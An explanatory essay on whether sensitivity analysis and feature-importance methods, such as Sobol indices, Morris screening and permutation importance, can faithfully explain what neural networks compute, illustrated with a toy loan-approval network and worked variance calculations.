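# Can statistical methods for large complex systems explain neural networks?

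## The question and the terms it uses

A deep neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing it through many layers of simple arithmetic. The output depends on the network's weights, which are the numbers it multiplies quantities by before adding them together. Large networks have billions of weights. A training procedure starts with random weights and adjusts them, example after example, until the outputs are close to the ones the designers want.

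Anyone with a copy of the network can read all of its parameters and every activation, the number that an internal unit produces for a given input. They can also repeat any run as often as they like. In that sense, as Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, researchers already have a complete description of the network. Yet they cannot say how it tells a cat from a dog, except by pointing to the list of numbers. Fewer than a hundred lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and practitioners understand that code well, but they understand the trained network less well. The computer scientist Jason Yosinski told the magazine Nautilus that understanding a network would take "some understanding of these 60 million numbers".

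Researchers in other fields long ago stopped trying to follow every part of the systems they study. Hydrologists and economists vary the inputs of a large model and see how the output changes. Neuroscientists silence a patch of brain tissue and see which abilities suffer, and statisticians reduce thousands of measurements to a handful. Machine-learning researchers have borrowed all of these methods. The question here is whether the methods can accurately describe what a network computes, or whether that requires different techniques.

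### A network small enough to read

In general terms, a network is a chain of functions. The first layer takes the input a₀ and computes a₁ = f₁(a₀), the second computes a₂ = f₂(a₁), and so on, with each layer using the activations of the one before. The last layer's result is the output. The weights are parameters of these functions and stay fixed once training ends, while the activations change with every input.

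Suppose a bank uses a very small network to decide on loans. It has two inputs, the applicant's yearly income and existing debt, both in tens of thousands of dollars, and two internal units:

- Unit A = max(0, income − 2 × debt)
- Unit B = income
- Score = 1 × unit A + 0 × unit B

The bank approves the loan if the score is at least 1. The "max" means that unit A outputs zero whenever the subtraction gives a negative number. Such kinks let a network compute more than a weighted sum. Training would hardly ever leave a weight of exactly zero on unit B, but the zero keeps the arithmetic simple. Here are four applicants and the district each lives in, which is not an input to the network.

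| Applicant | District | Income | Debt | Unit A | Unit B | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | North | 4 | 2.5 | 0 | 4 | 0 | Refuse |
| Omar | North | 3 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | Refuse |
| Lena | South | 6 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | Approve |
| Jack | South | 8 | 1 | 6 | 8 | 6 | Approve |

Statisticians measure how much a quantity varies using its variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. The four scores have a mean of 2, and their squared distances from it are 4, 4, 0 and 16, so their variance is 6. Several of the borrowed tools divide the variance among the inputs.

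### Watching and changing

Unit B has no effect on the scores, although its activations are closely correlated with them (0.96, on a scale from −1 to 1). A person who saw only unit B could sort the four applicants correctly, since the network approves every applicant whose activation is above 5 and refuses every applicant whose activation is below 5. But setting unit B to zero, or to a thousand, changes none of the scores. The two are correlated because income feeds both.

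The correlation comes from observation, and the finding that nothing changes comes from an intervention, a deliberate change to one quantity while the rest of the computation runs as before. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ranking of such evidence to language models that refuse harmful requests. If certain activations predict refusal, a researcher may conclude only that refusal can be read from that layer. If overwriting those activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher may conclude that this edit changes refusal under the conditions tested, but not that they have found *the* refusal mechanism or that the effect will survive a new kind of attack.

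Pearl's highest rung is the counterfactual, a claim about whether a different value would have changed the result for one particular input. In the loan network, a second run with the changed value is enough to check such a claim. Joshi and colleagues regard counterfactual claims about language models as largely unverifiable without controlled data. One difficulty is knowing what one has changed. If sentiment and topic always shift together in the available texts, analyzing those texts cannot establish which of the two a set of activations represents.

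People who know the distinction can still fail to apply it. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) describes this mistake in work on models that reason in activations rather than written words, where researchers often base claims about the reasoning on readings of those activations without showing that these drive the model's performance.

### One applicant or all of them

Ruth's score stays at zero if her income rises by 5,000 dollars or her debt falls by 2,000, because unit A is still on the flat side of its kink. In the same network with the same weights, an extra 1,000 dollars of income adds 0.1 to Jack's score and an extra 1,000 of debt subtracts 0.2, so debt matters twice as much as income for him.

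These results are local, meaning they hold around a single input. A global analysis varies all the inputs together over their whole range and describes how the network behaves across it. Both terms come from sensitivity analysis, the study of how variation in a model's inputs or settings changes its output. Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues (2023) note in *Bridging the Gap Between Machine Learning and Sensitivity Analysis* that the global kind has no unique definition. A global analysis also requires deciding which inputs to count and how often. Income would account for nearly all the variance in the scores among customers who all owe about 10,000 dollars, but debt would do so among customers with similar incomes and very different debts. Each result is correct for its own population. Income does matter to this network, although Ruth's case might suggest otherwise.

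### Faithful, plausible, accurate

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the network computes, and plausible if it convinces a reader. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued that researchers kept confusing the two. They also argued that asking people to rate explanations can measure only plausibility, because anyone who could judge whether an explanation was true would already understand the model and not need the explanation.

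A bank clerk might wrongly explain the four decisions by saying that the network turns down anyone who earns less than 50,000 dollars. This explanation sounds right and fits every row of the table, but an applicant with Ruth's income of 40,000 dollars and a debt of 10,000 dollars would score 2 and get the loan.

An explanation can also be useful without accurately describing how a model works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when the model's output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking highlights, catch more errors and do better at their task, even though the highlights would not show how the model reached any output.

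Accurate prediction of the outputs is a third property, and the easiest to mistake for faithfulness. The rule "refuse applicants from the north" reproduces all four decisions, although the network has no access to the district. Rudin (2018) gives a higher-stakes example in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again use age and criminal history but do not explicitly use race. Because race correlates with both in the data, a second model that does use race can closely match the predictions of a model that does not. A judge who reads the second model as an explanation of the first will wrongly conclude that the first uses race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS, a commercial risk score whose formula is secret.

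Rudin goes further and argues that every explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because a perfect one would be the model itself. But an explanation can be incomplete without being wrong. For example, "More debt never raises an applicant's score" is true of the loan network for every possible applicant, though it leaves out nearly everything else about the network. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect perfect faithfulness to remain unattainable (they call it a "unicorn"), and propose instead measuring degrees of faithfulness for particular models and particular regions of input.

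Researchers have not settled how to measure faithfulness. We can check a statement about the loan network against its weights, but for a large network researchers have to use indirect tests. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because the tests rely on different assumptions and their results vary across tasks and models.

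### Four questions

"Why did the network refuse Ruth?" can mean at least four things.

It can mean identifying which inputs matter. Income and debt do, and her district does not. The answer is usually a score for each input, and as Ruth and Jack show, the scores depend on whether the question is about a single applicant or all of them.

Explaining a network can mean saying what would happen if something were changed. The network would approve Ruth's loan if her income were 60,000 dollars, or if her debt were reduced to 15,000. Scores for the inputs do not contain those figures. The change can also be made inside the network, since setting unit A to 2 by hand gets Ruth approved with her form unchanged. These explanations cover only the network's output, and the network could be wrong about whether Ruth would repay the loan if she earned more.

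Ruth might instead ask which training data made the weight on "debt" 2. Perhaps the bank's records included a batch of heavily indebted borrowers who defaulted. Experiments on the finished network could not identify those borrowers. Suppose that retraining without them gave a weight of 1 instead of 2. Ruth's score would then be 4 − 2.5 = 1.5, and the bank would lend.

The last question is what steps the network carries out. It doubles the debt, subtracts that from the income, replaces a negative answer with zero and compares the result with 1. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) distinguish explaining why a model made a particular decision from explaining how it solves a general class of problems. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the second by trying to recover the algorithm inside a trained network.

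The same technique can serve several questions, so technique is a poor way to sort the tools. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) show that researchers use the same few methods to score inputs, training examples and internal components, such as removing one and recording how the output changes. Removal can score unit A as readily as income, but the score doesn't describe what unit A does. If unit A is set to zero, the bank refuses everybody, whether unit A computed a ratio or looked up a credit rating. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call this the difference between causal relevance and causal role in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*.

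Someone who knows the steps can work out which inputs matter and what any change would do. But knowing how the inputs affect the decisions isn't enough to work out the steps, even with unlimited experiments on the inputs. For example, a network that subtracts the debt twice makes exactly the same decisions as one that doubles the debt and then subtracts it. One assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg found behind existing tests of faithfulness is that two models with the same predictions must use the same reasoning process, which is false for these two networks.

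### Two expectations

Many statisticians do not see neural networks as unusual. Scholbeck and colleagues regard the interpretation of machine-learning models as a form of sensitivity analysis. They report that environmental modelling, nuclear safety and financial risk, among other fields, already use sensitivity analysis on complex systems, and that the European Union requires it in policy assessment. The builders of an earth-system model, which couples the atmosphere, oceans, land and sea ice, wrote every equation in it but still need statistics to learn which inputs drive the result. Being able to see inside a system therefore does not remove the need for statistical tools.

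Size need not make these methods fail either. Maleki, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Statistics*, conclude from two decades of work that a large number of dimensions is rarely the real obstacle if the problem has some simple structure to exploit. In their field's terms, a language model is a complicated estimator, analysed by finding meaningful intermediate variables and the relations among them. Some of the failures to date may then come from careless statistics. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) asks researchers to treat explanations as statistical estimates, report their uncertainty and test them against null models. These are comparison systems, such as the same network with random weights, that lack the structure researchers claim to have found. The paper says such care will probably not be enough, because several incompatible explanations can fit the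 same network equally well. Statisticians face the same problem in their own work, and call a question identifiable when the available evidence allows only one answer.

The opposing expectation starts from the fact that a network carries out an algorithm that nobody wrote down. Sharkey and colleagues cite a small network that learned modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces). It used a method built on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves, whereas a person would add and carry. Researchers worked this out only afterwards. On this view, the way to find such a method is to reverse engineer the network by breaking it into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposals.

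Temperature and pressure describe a gas well, even though it has far too many atoms to track individually. Lillicrap and Kording explain why this success may not carry over to neural networks. Atoms are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, whereas each cell in a brain may be unique and may carry traces of everything since birth. They think trained networks resemble brains in this respect. According to *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), neuroscientists have found that the activity of individual neurons is often not enough to show how a system computes, and they combine it with behaviour, wiring and the joint activity of whole populations.

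*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes the premise of reverse engineering as the belief that networks have a mechanistic description that humans can understand. Lillicrap and Kording are unsure that they do. Three rules are enough to play unbeatable tic-tac-toe, but nobody knows a compact way to state the value of a Go position, and a network that plays Go well may have to be about as complicated as the game. They suggest that researchers might start looking for a proof that such a network cannot be meaningfully understood.

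## Sensitivity analysis and the variance of the output

An analyst who can run a system on chosen inputs can do sensitivity analysis without a compact description of the system. The approach grew out of the statistical design of experiments. Researchers began applying it to simulations in the 1970s and 1980s, when computers became fast enough to run a model many times.

Scholbeck and colleagues describe two common uses of sensitivity analysis. Factor prioritisation ranks the inputs by their influence, so a hydrologist, for example, can see which soil measurement is worth making more precisely. Factor fixing identifies inputs with so little influence that the modeller can hold them constant to simplify the model. Engineers and environmental modellers also look for the regions of input space where the output varies most. They also check whether the model responds to its inputs the way the real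 system does, since a flood model that barely responds to rainfall probably contains a mistake.

Their case for treating the interpretation of machine-learning models as part of this field is partly historical. The decomposition goes back to a 1948 paper by the statistician Wassily Hoeffding, and the mathematician Ilya Sobol built his indices on it in 1990. Machine-learning researchers redeveloped one of its components in 2001 and called it partial dependence. They now call the whole decomposition the functional ANOVA (for "analysis of variance"), often without knowing where it came from.

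Scholbeck and colleagues represent the training and explanation of a model as a chain of functions, and note that each common interpretation method measures how the output of one of these functions responds to its inputs. Their argument depends partly on defining an explanation as something that always provides information about how the features influence the predictions. A list of the steps between input and output would not fit that definition, and they do not claim to cover every kind of interpretation. Their practical complaint is stronger. Machine learning has no agreed definition of a feature's true importance, so researchers often cannot compare the scores from different methods. Sensitivity analysts first decide what "important" should mean for the task, then pick a measure to match.

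### Splitting a function, then its variance

As an example, the function f = x₁ + x₂·x₃ has three independent inputs, each −1 or 1 with equal probability. Of the eight equally likely input combinations, two give an output of 2, two give −2 and four give 0, so the output has mean 0 and variance 2.

Hoeffding's decomposition rewrites a function of d inputs as a constant, plus a term for each input, plus a term for each pair of inputs, and so on up to a term for all of them together:

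f(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + … + f₁₂…d(x₁, …, x_d)

The constant f₀ is the average output. The term for one input is the output averaged over all the other inputs, with that input held fixed, minus f₀. This is written fᵢ(xᵢ) = E[f | xᵢ] − f₀, where E means "average" and the bar means "with this held fixed". The term for a pair is the average output with both inputs held fixed, minus f₀ and the two single-input terms. *Risk of estimators for Sobol' sensitivity indices based on metamodels* (Panin, 2019) states that only one decomposition meets these conditions if the inputs are independent and the variance is finite. The terms of that decomposition are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of f.

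In the example, holding x₁ at 1 gives an average output of 1, because x₂·x₃ averages to zero. Holding it at −1 gives −1, so f₁ = x₁. Holding x₂ at 1 leaves x₁ + x₃, which averages to zero, and the average is also zero when x₂ is held at −1. The term for x₂ alone is therefore zero, and so is the term for x₃. Their product appears only when both are held, as f₂₃ = x₂·x₃. This term is an interaction, an effect of several inputs together that is not the sum of their separate effects.

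A Sobol index is the variance of one of these terms divided by the variance of f. Analysts mostly report two numbers per input. The first-order index covers what the input does on its own:

Sᵢ = Var(E[f | xᵢ]) / Var(f)

The total index adds every interaction in which the input takes part. It equals the variance that remains, on average, when all the other inputs are held fixed:

Tᵢ = E[Var(f | all inputs except xᵢ)] / Var(f)

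| Input | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0.5 |
| x₃ | 0 | 0.5 |

The total indices add up to 1.5 because the indices for x₂ and x₃ both include their interaction. A modeller who looked only at the first-order column would fix both inputs and lose half the output variance, so the total index is the one to use for factor fixing.

The function x₁ − x₂·x₃ has the same variance as x₁ + x₂·x₃, and the same index for every input and every combination of inputs, yet the two outputs differ by 2 on each of the eight possible inputs. The variance is the same because calculating it squares each term, which removes the sign. Hoeffding's terms determine the function, since they add up to it, but a function of d inputs has 2^d of them. That is too many to write out for a network, so people report the variances.

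The indices still give some information about a function's overall shape. In the example, half the variance comes from a term with one input and half from a term with two, which gives an average of 1.5 inputs per term. Statisticians call this average the mean dimension. A function that only adds up the separate effects of its inputs has a mean dimension of exactly 1. Hahn (2022), in *Interpretability & Explainability of Black-Box Models*, uses the measure to compare the internal structure of several image-classifying networks.

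Variance is also a poor guide to rare events. Suppose an input shifts the output by 10 in one of every 10,000 runs and has no effect in the others. It adds only about 0.01 to the variance. If the other inputs contribute a variance of 1, this input gets an index of about 1 percent, and a modeller might well fix it at a constant value. Partly because of this problem, sensitivity analysts have measures that compare the whole distribution of outputs with and without an input fixed.

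### Counting the runs

Averages over all possible inputs are out of reach for most models, so analysts estimate them by Monte Carlo sampling, which means running the model on random inputs. A popular recipe, the Jansen estimator, starts with two tables of random inputs, A and B, each with N rows and a column for each input. For each input i, the analyst makes a third table, Cᵢ, by copying A and replacing column i with the one from B. Each row of Cᵢ then differs from the matching row of A in input i and nothing else. The average squared difference between their outputs gives the total index:

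Tᵢ ≈ (1/2N) Σ (f(row of A) − f(row of Cᵢ))² / Var(f)

For example, a row of A might be (1, 1, −1), with output 0, while the matching row of B has −1 in the second column. The row of C₂ is then (1, −1, −1), with output 2, and the squared difference is 4. In about half the rows, A and B have the same x₂ and the difference is zero, so the average is about 2. Halving it and dividing by the variance of 2 gives the correct value, 0.5. For the first-order index, the analyst compares Cᵢ with B instead, since they share only input i.

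The model has to run on A, on B, and on one extra table per input, for a total of N(d + 2) runs. This is manageable for a flood model with 20 inputs. An image classifier that takes colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, a standard size, has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 inputs. With N = 1,000, it would need about 150 million runs, which would take nearly two days at an assumed thousand images a second. Even then, the total indices would show that an input takes part in interactions, but not which other inputs are involved. There are about 11 billion pairs of inputs to check.

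### The Morris method

It is common practice in sensitivity analysis to run a cheap screen before paying for Sobol indices. The usual choice is a method that Max Morris published in 1991. The analyst picks a random starting point, changes one input by a step Δ, runs the model again, then changes the next input, and so on until every input has moved once. Each step yields an "elementary effect":

EEᵢ = (f(x with Δ added to xᵢ) − f(x)) / Δ

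A path through d inputs takes d + 1 runs, and the analyst follows r paths, each from a different starting point. With ten paths, the colour image would need about 1.5 million runs, a hundredth of the earlier figure.

Analysts then summarise the effects by their average and spread. In x₁ + x₂·x₃, moving x₁ from −1 to 1 always raises the output by 2, so its elementary effect is always 1 and the spread is zero. The elementary effect of x₂ equals x₃, which is 1 half the time and −1 the other half. These values average to zero, which would make x₂ look irrelevant, so analysts usually average the absolute values instead, which gives 1. The spread is also 1, which indicates that the effect of x₂ depends on another input or is not linear. The screen detects all three inputs and flags the two that interact. It cannot distinguish x₁ + x₂·x₃ from x₁ − x₂·x₃ either, because the average, the average absolute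 value and the spread are the same for both.

In *A Review of Global Sensitivity Analysis Methods*, Sadeghi and Matwin (2024) compared several such methods on a small network that recognises handwritten digits with 99 percent accuracy. They ranked the 784 pixels of each image with each method and measured how accurately the digits could be classified using only the top-ranked or only the bottom-ranked pixels. The Morris measures and the total Sobol index performed best. Morris had the best result when only the top 84 pixels remained, but accuracy was still below 80 percent. The methods also produced somewhat different rankings for the same network.

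They also judged a method better if it marked pixels near the centre, where the digits are. Marking those pixels makes a map plausible, but not necessarily faithful. A network could use the empty margins, for instance to tell a thin 1 from a wide 0, and a faithful map would then have to mark them.

### Regions instead of pixels

The number of runs, N(d + 2), falls quickly as the number of inputs d falls. Sensitivity analysts have long grouped inputs for this reason, and Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021) did the same with images in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*. They divided a picture into a grid of 11 by 11 regions and gave each region a random number between 0 and 1. A region keeps its original brightness at 1, turns black at 0, and is dimmed in between. These 121 numbers, rather than the pixels, are the inputs of the analysis.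 With N = 32, the analysis requires 32 × 123 = 3,936 runs per picture, which took about six seconds on the hardware of the time.

Random fading also picks up interactions that occlusion, a simpler method, misses. Occlusion blanks out one region at a time and records how far the network's score drops. If a network can recognise a face from either an eye or the mouth, covering just one may barely lower the score, and both will appear unimportant. Random fading sometimes darkens both at once, so it can detect their combined effect.

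To test their rankings, Fel and colleagues greyed out pixels in order of claimed importance and tracked the score for the correct class. A good ranking makes the score drop early, so lower numbers are better. The table gives the results for 2,000 images on four networks, along with those for integrated gradients, a rival method that needs access to the network's internals.

| Ranking | ResNet50V2 | VGG16 | EfficientNet | MobileNetV2 |
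|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.235 | 0.168 | 0.124 | 0.137 |
| Occlusion | 0.350 | 0.357 | 0.252 | 0.357 |
| Total Sobol index | 0.121 | 0.109 | 0.104 | 0.107 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.123 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.093 |

The Sobol ranking beats a random order on all four networks, but beats integrated gradients on only one. Occlusion does worse than random. Its failure to capture interactions can hardly explain this alone, so its poor result is weak evidence that interactions are important. Both the ranking and the grading come from blanking out parts of a picture, so a good grade means only that the ranking predicts how the network responds to partly blanked pictures.

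N = 32 is a very small sample. To check whether it was enough, Fel and colleagues used the ranking from 10,000 runs as a reference and compared the rankings from shorter analyses with it. With a coarser grid of 7 by 7, the rank correlation reached 0.8 after 1,000 runs and 0.97 after 7,000. The ranking therefore stabilizes, but the individual index values may need many more runs.

On text, the order of the methods reversed. Fel and colleagues took two networks that judge whether a film review is positive, one of them built on the language model BERT, and deleted words instead of fading regions. Occlusion did best, scoring 0.531 on BERT against 0.662 for the total Sobol index. They traced the gap to their sampling, which removed about half the words of each review on average, often including the words that expressed the reviewer's opinion. When they removed far fewer words, the Sobol method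 scored 0.527.

The network and the reviews were the same both times, and only the distribution of inputs changed. A Sobol index is always a share of the variance under some distribution. An engineer testing a bridge can often get that distribution from measurements of wind and traffic, but no measurement can determine how many words to delete from a film review.

Fel and colleagues also tried to restore the missing sign by multiplying each total index by 1 if blanking the region lowers the score and by −1 if it raises the score. At the input (1, 1, 1), setting x₂ to zero lowers x₁ + x₂·x₃ from 2 to 1 and raises x₁ − x₂·x₃ from 0 to 1, so the signed index distinguishes the two functions there. But both signs flip at (1, −1, 1), so the sign depends on the input and doesn't describe the function as a whole.

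### Small networks and a few chosen factors

Grouping is unnecessary if the network has few inputs. Miao and Matveev (2025), in *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models*, trained a network with ten hidden units to predict diabetes from eight measurements. It correctly classified 82.5 percent of the 200 test patients. They computed Sobol indices from increasingly large samples, up to 65,536 points, and found that even a network this small needs a large sample before the confidence intervals for the inputs' indices separate. Glucose, body mass index and age had the largest indices.

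They then retrained the network on four inputs, these three plus insulin, and its accuracy stayed at about 80 percent. A network trained on the other four inputs reached about 69 percent. This result is useful for a clinic that wants to take fewer measurements, but it is weaker evidence about the original network, because each retrained network is a new one trained only on the inputs it was given. If two measurements carry the same information, the original network might rely on one while a retrained network does just as well with the other.

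When the inputs are pixels, Miao and Matveev are right that the Sobol method is "practically impossible" to apply to the larger convolutional networks used for images. Kharyuk, Matveev and Oseledets (2025) applied it to such networks with other inputs in *Exploring specialization and sensitivity of convolutional neural networks*. They altered photographs with up to seven transformations at a time, such as blurring, rotating, removing the colour or erasing a rectangle. Their inputs were the settings of these transformations, their order, the class of object in the photograph, and whether the photograph came from the training set, which made eight factors in one experiment and ten in another.

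They also took individual activations as the output, instead of the network's final answer, and decomposed the variance of these activations in AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18. The closer a layer was to the network's final layer, the more of the variance came from the class of object and the less from the transformations. Some units deep in the networks were still sensitive to simple changes such as the loss of colour. The order of the transformations had a low first-order index and a high total index, like x₂ in the example, so it mattered only in combination with other factors.

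To check the indices, Kharyuk and colleagues damaged the networks by rescaling activations according to their sensitivity to one transformation. If the indices were right, this should have disrupted the network's handling of that transformation more than its handling of others. With first-order indices, this happened most clearly for blurring, colour removal, erasing and changes of hue. With total indices, the pattern mostly disappeared, presumably because a total index includes the effects of other factors. So the indices do identify units related to a transformation, at least in the clearer cases, but they don't show what those units compute. For example, a unit that detects red objects and a unit that measures overall colourfulness would both react to the loss of colour.

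Analysts with slow models can also save runs by fitting a simple formula, called a surrogate, to a modest number of runs and computing the indices from the formula. Bahr, Poßner and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Image Classification Models Using Generalized Polynomial Chaos*, used polynomials to study a network that finds defects in weld seams. They varied the brightness, rotation and tilt of one photograph in 1,000 combinations. Tilt alone accounted for 37 percent of the variance, brightness for 17 percent and rotation for 11 percent. Interactions made up the remaining 35 percent, and nearly half of that came from brightness and tilt together. Testing the lighting and the camera angle separately would miss this joint effect.

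In a second experiment, Bahr and colleagues tested a network that BMW uses to check that its cars carry the right emblem. They physically turned emblems in front of a camera and changed the lighting. With only 100 photographs, the interaction of brightness and rotation accounted for 40 percent of the variance, the largest share. But the polynomial surrogate had a relative error of 0.23, compared with 0.057 for the weld seams. The indices are calculated from the polynomial, so they add up to 100 percent however badly it fits the network, and a reader who sees only the indices can't tell that the emblem results are much less reliable. Bahr and colleagues also leave open whether the result for one photograph of a weld carries over to others.

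Surrogates help little when there are many inputs. For one common family of polynomials, Panin proves a bound on the squared error of the indices that shrinks like (n / ln n)^(−p/d), where n is the number of runs, d the number of inputs, and p a measure of how smooth the function is. If p = 2 and we ignore the logarithm, ten times as many runs divide the bound by ten for two inputs, and by less than two for eight inputs. For 121 inputs, the number of regions in an 11 by 11 grid, they lower it by about 4 percent. Networks with many kinks, like the one in unit A of the loan network, are also not especially smooth.

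### Inputs that depend on one another

So far the inputs have been independent, but they rarely are in the data that networks learn from. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours, the words in a sentence depend on each other, and among diabetes patients the older women have had more pregnancies.

The problem arises even for x₁ + x₂. Suppose both inputs are still −1 or 1 with equal probability, but their correlation is 0.8. The variance of the output rises from 2 to 3.6. Knowing x₁ now also reveals most of x₂, so each input has a first-order index of 0.9, and the two add up to 1.8. Each total index is only 0.1, because x₁ varies little once x₂ is fixed, and vice versa. The total index is supposed to include an input's own effect plus all its interactions, yet here it is smaller than the index for the input's own effect. An analyst who trusted the total indices would fix both inputs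 as unimportant, which would make the output constant.

Scholbeck and colleagues point out that when inputs are dependent, the decomposition may no longer be unique, and the output's variance includes covariances between its terms. The simplest response is to ignore the dependence and vary each input independently. This fixes both problems, but it also runs the network on inputs unlike anything in its training. Picking each of an image's 150,528 numbers independently produces static. Fading regions independently keeps parts of the picture recognisable, but it adds a patchwork of dark squares that few real photographs have.

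One defence of using such inputs is that the network's outputs for them are real. Scholbeck and colleagues accept this but question the value of an explanation if the model does not reflect anything in the world at those points. The defence is partly right when the question is what the network computes.

Suppose x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data. The functions x₁ + x₂, 2x₁ and 2x₂ give the same output on every realistic input, so no analysis confined to such inputs can determine which one the network computes. A single run on an unrealistic input, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, distinguishes them because their outputs are 0, 2 and −2. A sensitivity index averaged over thousands of unrealistic runs is less useful, since it divides up variance that rarely arises when people use the network.

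These repairs all have drawbacks. Analysts can restrict elementary effects to regions where the training data are dense, but they then have to locate those regions, and they lose the runs that could distinguish x₁ + x₂ from 2x₁. They can also keep the covariances and split each input's share of the variance into its own contribution and a part due to correlation. In the example with a correlation of 0.8, each input's share is half the variance, with 0.28 from the input itself and 0.22 from the correlation. Kharyuk and colleagues report that such a decomposition is difficult to construct in general. Modelling the dependence explicitly requires a statistical model of the input data, which is itself hard to build for photographs or sentences.

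Kharyuk and colleagues used Shapley values, which average an input's contribution over all the orders in which inputs can be added and always sum to the total variance. They needed them because in one of their designs a transformation could be switched off, which made its settings depend on the switch. For AlexNet with eight factors, they used about 3.9 million samples for the Shapley values and 2.4 million for the Sobol indices. That is feasible with eight factors, but they sampled only some of the orders, because eight factors can be added in 40,320 orders and each further factor multiplies that number.

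Sensitivity analysis shows which inputs matter, for a stated distribution and grouping of the inputs, but it doesn't answer the other three questions one can ask about a network. It gives the average size of the effect of a change, but not its direction or the resulting output, so it can't show what would get Ruth's loan approved. The indices don't identify the training data responsible. They also don't reveal the network's steps, since even two functions that disagree on every input can have identical indices.

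## Feature importance and the removal of inputs

Sobol indices divide up the variance of a network's output. Computing them doesn't involve the correct answers, so they can't show whether an input improves the predictions. They also average over many cases, so they can't show what decided Ruth's application. Feature importance methods address both gaps by removing an input and recording what changes. But a network with two inputs cannot run on one, so something has to replace the missing value, and the scores depend heavily on the replacement.

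### Shuffling a column

Permutation importance, which the statistician Leo Breiman introduced in 2001, takes the replacement values from other rows of the same data set. The analyst runs the model on N examples and records the average loss, a measure of how far the predictions are from the true answers. The analyst then shuffles one input's values among the examples, leaves everything else in place, runs the model again, and subtracts the first loss from the second:

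PIⱼ = (1/N) Σ L(yᵣ, f(xᵣ with input j taken from row π(r))) − (1/N) Σ L(yᵣ, f(xᵣ))

Here yᵣ is the true answer for row r, L is the loss and π is the random reordering. Analysts usually average over several reorderings. *On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks* (Saha, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as a global view of how much a model relies on each feature.

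Suppose the loan network's four decisions were all correct, and let the loss be the share of wrong decisions, which starts at zero. When the debts are shuffled, Ruth wrongly gets a loan if she receives Jack's debt of 10,000 dollars, which happens in a quarter of the reorderings. The same goes for Omar. Lena and Jack get their loans whichever debt they receive. The average share of wrong decisions is (¼ + ¼) / 4 = 0.125, which is the importance of debt. Shuffling the incomes gives Ruth, Omar and Lena the wrong decision half the time each, so the importance of income is 0.375. A given change in debt moves Jack's score twice as far as the same change in income, but income comes out three times as important because incomes differ more than debts among these four people.

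An input can strongly affect the output and have zero permutation importance. Suppose the right answer is x, and a badly trained network computes x + z, where z is unrelated noise with variance 1. The mean squared loss is 1 both before and after shuffling z, because the shuffle replaces one random error with another. Permutation importance measures the change in loss, so it is zero for z even though the network uses z. The shuffle does change the outputs, by a mean squared difference of 2.

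The Jansen estimator from sensitivity analysis compares outputs in the same way. If a model fits its target exactly and its inputs are independent, permutation importance under squared loss is twice the total Sobol index times the variance of the output. This equality does not generally hold when the model makes errors or the inputs depend on each other.

### Two inputs with the same information

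Let x₂ be an exact copy of x₁, with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the target equal both. One network outputs x₁ and another outputs (x₁ + x₂)/2. Both networks predict the target exactly on all real data.

Shuffling x₁ in the first network replaces it with an independent draw. The average squared difference between two independent draws is twice the variance, so the importance of x₁ is 2. The importance of x₂ is 0. In the second network, shuffling either input moves the output half as far, so the squared error is a quarter as large and each input has an importance of 0.5. Other ways of removing an input give other results. The table shows the increase in squared loss from removing each input.

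| How the input is removed | Network x₁ | Network (x₁ + x₂)/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle it | 2 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Draw it independently many times and average the outputs | 1 and 0 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| Draw it given the other input | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Retrain without it | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

Each row measures something different. Shuffling shows how much accuracy would suffer if the input became garbage, for example because a broken sensor returned random readings. Averaging over independent draws shows how good the predictions would be if the network's output no longer varied with that input. The numbers for averaging are smaller because it cancels the noise that a single random draw adds.

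Sampling x₁ from its distribution given x₂ shows whether x₁ carries information that x₂ lacks. Here it doesn't, because x₂ determines x₁ exactly. Retraining without x₁ shows whether the task requires it. The result describes a new network, as it did when Miao and Matveev retrained diabetes networks on fewer measurements, and it can't distinguish the two original networks.

Like the low total Sobol indices of correlated inputs, the zeros in the last two rows could mislead someone into discarding both inputs.

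### Inputs that never occur

Only the first two methods distinguish the networks, by running the networks on unrealistic inputs. Sensitivity analysis does the same when it varies dependent inputs independently. Each network was trained only on cases where the two inputs agree, so its behaviour elsewhere may be accidental.

A third network outputs (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 100(x₁ − x₂). It is also perfect on real data, because x₁ and x₂ are always equal there. Shuffling gives each input an importance of about 20,000. Anyone who used that number to explain the network's predictions on real data would infer an enormous influence that is absent from them.

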